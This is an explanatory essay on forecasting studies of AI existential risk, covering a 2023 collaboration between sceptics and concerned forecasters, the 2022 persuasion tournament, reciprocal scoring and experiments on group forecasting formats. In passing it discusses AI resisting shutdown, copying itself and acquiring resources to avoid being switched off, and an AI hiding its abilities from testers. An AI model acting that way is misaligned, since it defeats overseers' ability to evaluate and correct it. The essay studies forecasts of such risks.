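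Both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than the event in Carlsmith's essay, in which people permanently lose power. If AI took over the world but kept a billion people alive in comfort, that would probably meet Carlsmith's definition but not the study's.

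Participants argued on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had an hour-long call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

Only the sceptics received a reading list, which included Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

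### From 250 ideas to four questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the staff picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into precise questions and asked everyone for ten-minute forecasts. That produced 33 questions. The staff then rewrote the best ideas more carefully as four questions. Participants spent about an hour on each and wrote full rationales. The four questions concerned AI regulation, dangerous abilities in AI models, two or more incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people, and a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070.

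Some good ideas did not produce useful questions. Both sides cared about instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would all seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The staff asked whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. The median participant on each side said the answer would not change their view. One concerned participant thought such examples were easy to produce, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. A question about 4% annual growth in the American economy did equally badly, partly because many participants didn't find 4% very surprising by past standards. One pointed to growth in the late 1990s.

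The time allowed also affected the answers. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that escalating deaths caused by AI would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. With an hour, the median for nearly the same question was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median describes the group poorly. But if fifty more minutes can turn a warning sign into a reassuring one, the ten-minute answers to the other questions are shaky too.

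### The estimates before and after

| | Start of April 2023 | End of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised hers only to correct a typing error. The group's median rose while its mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, so their changes accounted for nearly all of the five-point reduction in the gap between the two groups' medians.

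Three of those six credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were starting to take an interest, and many leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which is not clearly a more optimistic forecast. The sixth gave no reason. If these accounts are right, the sceptics' arguments moved at most three people.

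The policy news also exposed an inconsistency in the conditional forecasts, which Rosenberg and colleagues point out themselves. The concerned participants mostly said that particular policies would change their estimates little. For instance, the median participant expected no change if the American government required companies to test AI systems before release. Yet three of them changed their estimates after a few weeks of political attention that fell well short of any such law.

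### Did the groups misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the simplest being that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other properly. In a final survey, every participant listed the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing literally everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are theoretical and lack real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same points for the sceptics' side. The sceptics were about as good at listing the concerned side's arguments, which included the speed of progress, the difficulty of making AI pursue what people want, and the commercial pressure to cut corners.

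The sceptics got the emphasis wrong in one place. They were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern is that people should be careful about terrible outcomes even when these are unlikely. That is a reason for caution when the probability is 0.1%, but the concerned participants thought the outcome was fairly likely.

The report describes this as "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in its summary, but as "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems about right, because the researchers judged for themselves how well the two lists matched, and someone can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. A harder test would mix real sceptics' rationales with imitations written by concerned participants, and ask sceptics to pick out the fakes.

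Still, the result is some evidence against the view that superforecasters dismiss AI risk because they haven't read enough about it. In their 80 hours, nine sceptical superforecasters read a good deal, questioned three sets of experts and barely changed their forecasts.

### What will 2030 settle?

The two sides might also have disagreed about what would happen by 2030. If so, a few well-chosen questions should have accounted for much of the gap. The best question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. One of its two versions was the top convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question was the top crux for only seven.

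The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking for this question, under the false names that the institute gave them.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

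With the institute's compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap falls by about one point, and the institute's logarithmic measure of disagreement falls by 5.35%. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Blake would hardly move and Yael's possible later estimates must average out to her present one. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. They should therefore expect to converge only if the event is less likely than Yael thinks, and then mainly because she would worry less if it didn't happen.

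Other concerned participants disagreed with Yael about what a positive result would mean. Five would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but one, Ume, would have gone from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would hide its abilities, so an AI that showed them to its testers would probably be on our side. The wording added to the confusion, because the short version of the question leaves unclear whether renting servers from several companies under different names would count as avoiding shutdown, or whether the AI would have to do something far harder, such as breaking into a guarded data centre.

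Growth above 15% divided people in the same way. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent, on the concerned side, saw such growth as proof that AI had become powerful. Stella, on the same side, had noticed that the question didn't count production by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean people had learned to control it. After a "yes", her estimate of the risk would fall to 1% and his would rise to 60%. The concerned participants learned more from this question than from any other, but its answer would be expected to drive the two sides further apart.

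For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said it wouldn't affect them. That question was the worst for bringing the sides together, and was expected to increase a typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

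Rosenberg and colleagues found that none of the questions they tried explains much of the dispute alone. They conclude that expectations about 2030 explain little of it, but their results don't establish this broader claim because they had no forecasts for several events together. *The Crux List*, a long blog post of questions about losing control of AI, suggests a reason why single cruxes might be weak. Its writer couldn't reduce the list to a few central questions and thought this reflected the nature of the problem. If opinions about AI risk rest on dozens of separate judgements, a crux that removes 5% of a disagreement may be a fairly good one.

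### A thousand years

A third possibility was that the groups expected different long-run outcomes. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a broader set of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical country's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 (it was about 5.7 in 2020–2022).

| When AI causes such a disaster | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
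|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of disaster for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics. Most of the concerned participants' 40% falls before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. (The sceptics' medians add up to nearly 110%, since each row may have a different person in the middle. Adding their first three rows gives about 40%, so the 30% is itself approximate.)

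The survey changed two things at once, so the agreement is less remarkable than it looks after the earlier 0.12% and 20%. Including milder disasters raises the sceptics' forecast from a fraction of 1% to 7.6% before 2100, but the gap in percentage points remains just as large. Extending the period then narrows the gap. The table offers less comfort to readers who care whether anybody survives than to those who care whether AI goes badly in some way.

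The sides also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned participants and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said "never". Yet both groups were confident that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics attributed the delay to jobs that would still need a person, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that people would build such AI but choose not to use it widely. They gave that last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% from the concerned side.

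The groups also disagreed about what goals AI would have. Sceptics thought that only a few of the many possible goals would require everyone's death. Concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any goal might have reason to take the resources people live on, or to remove people as a threat.

The two sides disagreed about timing on several separate questions, which is good evidence that the disagreement is real. There is much weaker evidence that they agree about the next thousand years, because Rosenberg and colleagues say that nobody has shown an ability to forecast technology over long periods, and a sceptic who gives 20% to the years between 2200 and 3023 may only mean that a lot can happen in 800 years.

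### What counts as an extraordinary claim

Finally, the disagreement might have been about more than AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed on which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a lifetime. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves, since the arrival of humans had been a disaster for many large animals.

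The sceptics thought a catastrophe that required many steps was unlikely because at least one step would usually fail. Several concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival, which they thought required many things to go right. Soares had raised this objection to Carlsmith's six steps, and the two groups in this collaboration still disagreed about it after hearing each other's version.

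This explanation may be the most interesting of the four, but it is the least tested. The researchers based it mostly on what participants wrote and said, and left a detailed analysis for later. The choice of cruxes supports it somewhat, since people who disagreed only about facts should have cared more when the other side's experts changed their minds. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who are trained to start from how often similar things have happened, while the concerned side were people who work on or study AI. Their professions might explain the difference just as well as any deeper outlook.

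*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on AI debates in Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The dispute over which side has the burden of proof doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying it by checking whether the same people also distrust long theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI.

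### Was so little movement a failure?

If the medians are typical, the 22 participants spent roughly 1,200 hours on the project. The two sides' forecasts moved only from 0.1% and 25% to 0.12% and 20%, and much of that change came from the news, so a legislator would still have to choose between very different estimates. The sides can't both be right to be so confident in such different numbers. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same starting beliefs can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge between them. The remaining gap therefore means that the two sides began from different beliefs, or that at least one of them doesn't trust how the other reasons, and eight weeks of argument did little to resolve either problem.

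In the study's defence, the participants saw no new evidence and only exchanged arguments, many of which they must have met before. A larger shift might have been worse. Delphi panels often converge because members drift towards the middle, and a sceptic who rose to 5% out of politeness would have made the results look better but less informative. The participants kept their positions while describing each other's fairly well, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the gap between their forecasts.

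Laboratory science also gives a reason for patience. In ordinary adversarial collaborations, only about a third of participants clearly say they changed their minds after seeing the data. The institute's participants have agreed on the questions, but the answers are not due until 2030. The study failed to produce one number that both sides accept, but it recorded what each side expects and what each says would change its mind. That record will be far more useful if somebody asks the same 22 people for new estimates in 2030.

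### Selection, hours and the missing comparison

The institute deliberately recruited people whose views were far apart, which makes the disagreement easier to study but exaggerates its size. A specialist who put the risk at 3% would have fitted neither side. Such people might have changed their forecasts more, and they might have explained one side's views to the other. The concerned participants were also recruited through one funder's network, so the study can't show how AI researchers in general would have responded.

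Because the sceptics worked longer, the study was a fairly good test of whether long exposure to the case for alarm makes sceptics more worried. It was a weaker test of whether long exposure to sceptics reassures concerned people, since the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the whole project and had no sceptical reading list. The concerned side still moved further, which counts somewhat against the idea that hours of engagement drive people's estimates. The sceptics may have worked longer because they had more to learn or because they were more diligent. The researchers noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more often and answered more emails.

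Each side had only 11 people, so its median is one person's answer, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the data can't reliably separate many of the cruxes from one another. Views also varied within the two camps. The concerned participants disagreed about whether the METR result or rapid growth would be good or bad news, so an average for "the concerned view" may not match what any of them believed.

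The most serious gap is the lack of a control group. A group of similar people could have made estimates at the beginning of April and the end of May without joining the discussions, which would have taken only two short surveys. Without this comparison, nobody can say how much of the five-point fall would have happened anyway. Those two months were unusually eventful, and only the participants' own explanations are available to separate the effect of the news from that of the arguments. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the version of the study published in Risk Analysis in 2025, uses the same kind of before-and-after comparison and has the same problem.

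## The persuasion tournament and its accuracy

The sceptics in the 2023 study came from a much larger event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity, and tried to change each other's minds. Karger planned it with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. When COVID-19 arrived, some people claimed to have predicted it, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what a large group believed about such risks. Many people relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*.

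The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited teams to write explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction", whereas a speaker can win a public debate by making the audience's views less accurate.

### From private forecasts to mixed teams

About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. The tournament had four stages:

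1. Each participant made private forecasts and explained them.
2. Participants joined teams of people like themselves, with superforecasters on some teams and experts from several fields on others, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined superforecasters and experts in mixed teams, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants first made forecasts privately, as in a Delphi panel, which let the organisers measure how much discussion changed those forecasts. Unlike Delphi panelists, they could then reply to one another directly, and they wrote about five million words in total.

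Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. The organisers had spent about six months writing definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

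### What earned a prize

The organisers promised bonuses for forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, and set money aside to pay them. They based the bonuses on a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts.

The organizers also offered cash prizes for persuasion, which went to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Voting was a compromise, because nobody could check whether a rationale about 2100 had moved people in the right direction. The votes may also have favored explanations that teammates already agreed with.

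Accuracy bonuses can't work for forecasts about 2100 either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it is hard to make anyone care about winning $10 for a forecast that resolves that late.

### Scoring forecasts by other forecasts

The organisers responded by using reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict another group's forecasts without seeing them and earn more the closer they get. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended this method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

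The reasoning is that a careful group's answer depends on the evidence, so forecasters need to weigh the evidence carefully themselves to predict it. The choice of group therefore matters a great deal. Karger said that forecasters asked to predict the view of a random person in New York on a complicated question might simply say 50%.

Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for reporting what she expects the other group to say, which may differ from what she believes. Suppose she thinks a risk is 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from their answer and they do say 1%, her penalty is 0.0081 for reporting 10% and zero for reporting 1%. She therefore expects to score best by reporting an estimate she considers ten times too low. If she knows of a danger that the superforecasters have overlooked, reciprocal scoring gives her no reason to account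 for it in her estimate.

The organisers therefore collected three numbers for each long-range risk. Participants gave their own estimate, with no payment attached, and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would estimate. The published results mostly use the participants' own estimates.

Karger and his colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions that later resolved. They paid one group of 500 for accuracy and another 500 for predicting the forecasts of a set of superforecasters, and did not pay the remaining 500 for accuracy. The first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. This supports reciprocal scoring where superforecasters have a good record, but it can't show that their forecasts for 2100 are a good target.

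According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This pattern could appear even if they were no better at judging risk, because people may assume that others think as they do. If everyone did so and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, a participant whose own estimate was 0.5% would predict that median almost perfectly and one at 20% would miss badly, whatever the true risk. Karger and colleagues did find that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried others were, but that mistake is little evidence about the risk from AI.

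### Three per cent and 0.38%

The table gives the median estimates for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The first row covers all the experts, and the other rows cover specialists in the relevant risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | About the same |
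| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |

The groups' agreement about natural causes counts against the explanation that experts exaggerate every danger. For some of these causes there is a record to go on, since people know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The groups disagreed about dangers with no similar precedent.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about AI's abilities than about what would follow from them. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. But AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. In a later survey, when superforecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. So convincing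 them that AGI was coming would still have left their estimate well below the experts' 3%.

### How far did anyone move?

In the private first stage, AI experts had put the risk of extinction from AI at 6% and superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and nearly all the movement came from the experts. Their estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end.

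Karger put little weight on even this convergence. The statistical test behind it assumes that forecasts are independent, but the participants had been talking to each other for months. News about AI safety may also have reassured the experts. As in a Delphi panel, dropout can also shift a group's forecasts even if nobody changes their mind. A reader's comment on the announcement gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

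Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found it puzzling that forecasters with money at stake had not converged after exchanging millions of words. Their 2025 paper suggests that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no result will embarrass them. In support, it notes that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

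This explanation is plausible, but an honest forecaster who expects progress to accelerate would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger himself said that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

The way people argued may explain some of the failure. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, described exchanges that stalled after an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Exchanges tended to go better when one person could point to a fact the other had forgotten, and the other then revised their forecast.

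### Percentages or odds

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list and found that several people picked the lowest probability listed. Those people may have meant only "very unlikely" both times. By September 2024 nobody had repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller for these groups, because experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable,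 but the effect could be thousands of times smaller and still matter as much as the disagreement between the two groups.

### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The institute counted 172 questions in all, presumably because many covered several dates.

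Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
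| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than answering 50% every time. The experts' forecast for Olympiad gold was close to the 8% Christiano gave in the same year.

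The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But forecasting errors on AI questions tend to be correlated, so the evidence for the experts' view is closer to two or four to one, which is useful but far from decisive.

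Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Specialists in both fields expected faster change than generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology in their own field, as well as from knowing more about AI.

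Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the third percentile.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored forecasts of little or no change. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

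### Does a good record for 2025 help with 2100?

The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament is weak evidence that forecasting skill and opinions about risk are unrelated. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for a good part of each person's score, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Most participants were also about equally accurate, so there was little variation in accuracy to compare with their opinions. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and a forecaster could do well on some of them by knowing, for example, that nuclear weapons would probably go unused.

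Karger had expected a muddled result. In 2024 he pointed out that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given similar forecasts for the next few years. The institute tried to solve this problem in its later work on cruxes.

The groups did differ on training costs. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected about $65 million. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted in 2023 that a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Karger thought both forecasts would prove too low, the superforecasters' more so, but he didn't expect people's forecasts of training costs to reveal much about their views on extinction.

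Waiting until 2100 would hardly help either because, as Alexander noted, humanity's survival would be almost no evidence of who had been right. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to one. A reader who began evenly divided between the two groups would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

A question that resolves in 2030 is more promising because it concerns AI and the two groups' forecasts differ. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, so it depends on one man's judgement. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The result would favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

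### The critics

Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's estimate, so he had a motive to find fault with the tournament. But he began by rejecting two explanations for the low numbers that would have suited him. He didn't think bad incentives could explain them, since the organisers had mostly paid for things other than predicting extinction. He also didn't think the forecasters were incompetent, because they had used long historical records sensibly where these existed, as with natural pandemics.

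He was more persuaded by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who had taken part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met there, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said he had seen only a small fraction of the participants, so his account can't describe all of them, but the organisers did define "expert" broadly.

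His other complaint was that there were too many questions. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 of the 59 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. One superforecaster thought AI could never understand cause and effect, and McCluskey changed that person's mind, or at least made them less sure, by pointing to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation. He suspected that the same person had several similar doubts that the two of them never discussed.

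McCluskey acknowledged that he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed with people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had almost forgotten intelligent people held that view. He had a strong objection to the superforecasters' estimates but couldn't state it well. Recruiting people who sincerely hold a view doesn't ensure that they will come prepared to present the evidence for it.

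A participant on the sceptical side made the opposite complaint in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious critics such as Quintin Pope. Both men may be right, since each was describing the people he met.

Other participants reported less discussion than the five million words suggest. One said that only about a third of his group joined in. Another waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. A biology expert couldn't persuade superforecasters that new techniques made engineered diseases more dangerous, partly because the tournament had a policy against sharing hazardous information. Experts may be unable to make a strong objection in any format if its details would help somebody build a weapon.

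Participants also disliked the medium. They exchanged written comments with teammates they knew mostly by anonymous usernames, and one said he had kept wanting to set up calls. Another commenter wondered whether putting superforecasters and experts on separate teams had made each side more stubborn. Nobody can tell from the results, because the organisers didn't run a version that began with mixed teams.

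The sample may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger added that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks negligible, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster. These absences would raise the superforecasters' median and lower the experts', so the true gap might be wider than the one in the table.

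The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The organisers went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and most kept their estimates. Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real, and lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%.

### What the organisers answered

Karger accepted some of this criticism. He agreed that there had been too many questions, that the debate needed more structure, and that he couldn't say what wider population his experts represented. He was less apologetic about the quality of the discussion. He said some conversations were excellent and some resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", but he thought people had engaged more than in any earlier study of these risks. He also pointed out that a critic can always say participants should have spent longer. The 2023 study partly tested that objection,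 and more time didn't produce agreement there either.

His answer on dropout was weaker. He said it was a big problem for measuring how far people moved, but not for the final estimates, because the people who left probably wouldn't have changed their minds much. Nobody knows whether they would have. Even if none of them would have, their departure would have shifted the final median if they held different views from the experts who stayed.

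In a post about the next tournament, Avital Morris and the institute proposed stricter rules for argument, modelled on adversarial collaboration. They wanted to reward good questions as carefully as good forecasts, because the camps had given similar forecasts on so many of the 2022 questions. They also suggested asking how likely a disaster would be under different policies, which legislators could use more easily than a single overall probability.

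Karger drew a different lesson from the tournament when he designed a study of nuclear risk with 100 experts. Few people had changed their forecasts during four months of discussion, so he decided to survey the experts without bringing them together, and perhaps survey them again later. Fewer experts should drop out this way, but they won't exchange objections.

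## Experiments that compare the formats directly

Each of the main studies of AI forecasts used a single format. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament and the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration both lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. These results don't show which format changes people's forecasts more, because the studies had different participants, defined catastrophe differently and took place amid different news.

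To isolate the effect of a format, researchers have to randomly assign participants from one pool to different formats and ask them all the same questions. They have done this with students, managers and language models. They mostly used questions with known answers, or business plans that judges could mark straight away, so it takes some care to apply their results to forecasts of AI in 2050.

### Four ways to estimate a percentage

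In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Graefe and Armstrong randomly divided 227 students into 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups using each format. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages. For one question, they were given the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 1900 (4.1%) and had to estimate the share in 2000.

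| Format | What the members did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Gave estimates and comments anonymously by computer, saw everyone's, and revised once | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Wrote private estimates, discussed them at a table, then wrote new private estimates | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Used play money to trade shares that would pay out the correct percentage | 7.07 |
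| Meeting | Talked until they agreed on an answer | 7.21 |

The researchers took the median of the final estimates as the group's answer for Delphi panels and nominal groups. For markets, they used the last price, because a trader who thinks the price is too low can buy shares and push it up.

The best and worst formats were only 1.6 points apart, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi panels beat meetings on two of the ten questions and tied on the other eight, while markets lost to meetings on three. Graefe and Armstrong also averaged the estimates that members had written before any contact with their group. Only Delphi did reliably better than this average, by a small margin.

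Before the experiment, eight specialists in these methods correctly predicted that Delphi would come first and meetings last, but they wrongly expected markets to come second. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the markets suffered because traders couldn't explain themselves. A rising price shows that somebody disagrees but not why, much like a Delphi round in which members see only the numbers. The experiment may also have been a poor test of markets because the traders were novices with one hour to learn. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems.

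AI panels probably have more to gain from structure than these students did. The students all knew roughly the same things about American demography, so they had little to tell each other, and none had authority over the others. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse where people hold different pieces of information or defer to rank. Both are common among AI experts, one of whom may know about chip supply and another about tax law. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

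The students also rated their formats, and they liked nominal groups best on nearly every measure and markets least. Delphi members reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while people in meetings were the least confident. These ratings give an organiser who worries about busy experts dropping out some reason to choose a nominal group, which works much like the IDEA protocol.

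### Averaging the answers of small groups

Discussion can add much more when it takes place in many separate small groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested this on 5,180 people at a live event in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017). A speaker on stage asked eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave everyone 20 seconds to write down each answer. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

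Averaging all the first answers cut the error by 52% compared with individual answers, which is the usual benefit of combining estimates. But the average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individuals' answers. A second chance to think can't explain this, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the second answers reduced the error by less than 3% compared with averaging the first.

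The groups' agreed answers also contained less of the error that most people share, which averaging can't remove. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the agreed answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but none was as accurate. They also repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people and asked how each group had decided. On average, members rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, and rated averaging their estimates 5 or less.

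Accuracy also depended on the number of groups. Discussion brought answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so some of the groups' errors cancelled out. One or two groups were no more accurate than the same number of people answering separately, but the average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

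Someone with 50 AI experts could therefore split them into ten groups of five, keep each group from seeing the other groups' answers, and average the results. In the last stage of the 2022 tournament, by contrast, each team saw other teams' forecasts.

It's unclear how much this would help. In a group of five, somebody may remember the height of a similar building, but nobody can know from memory when AI will take over AI research. Experts can still correct each other on facts that go into a forecast, such as whether the law requires a person to sign a company's accounts. But if all ten groups have read the same reports, they may make the same mistakes.

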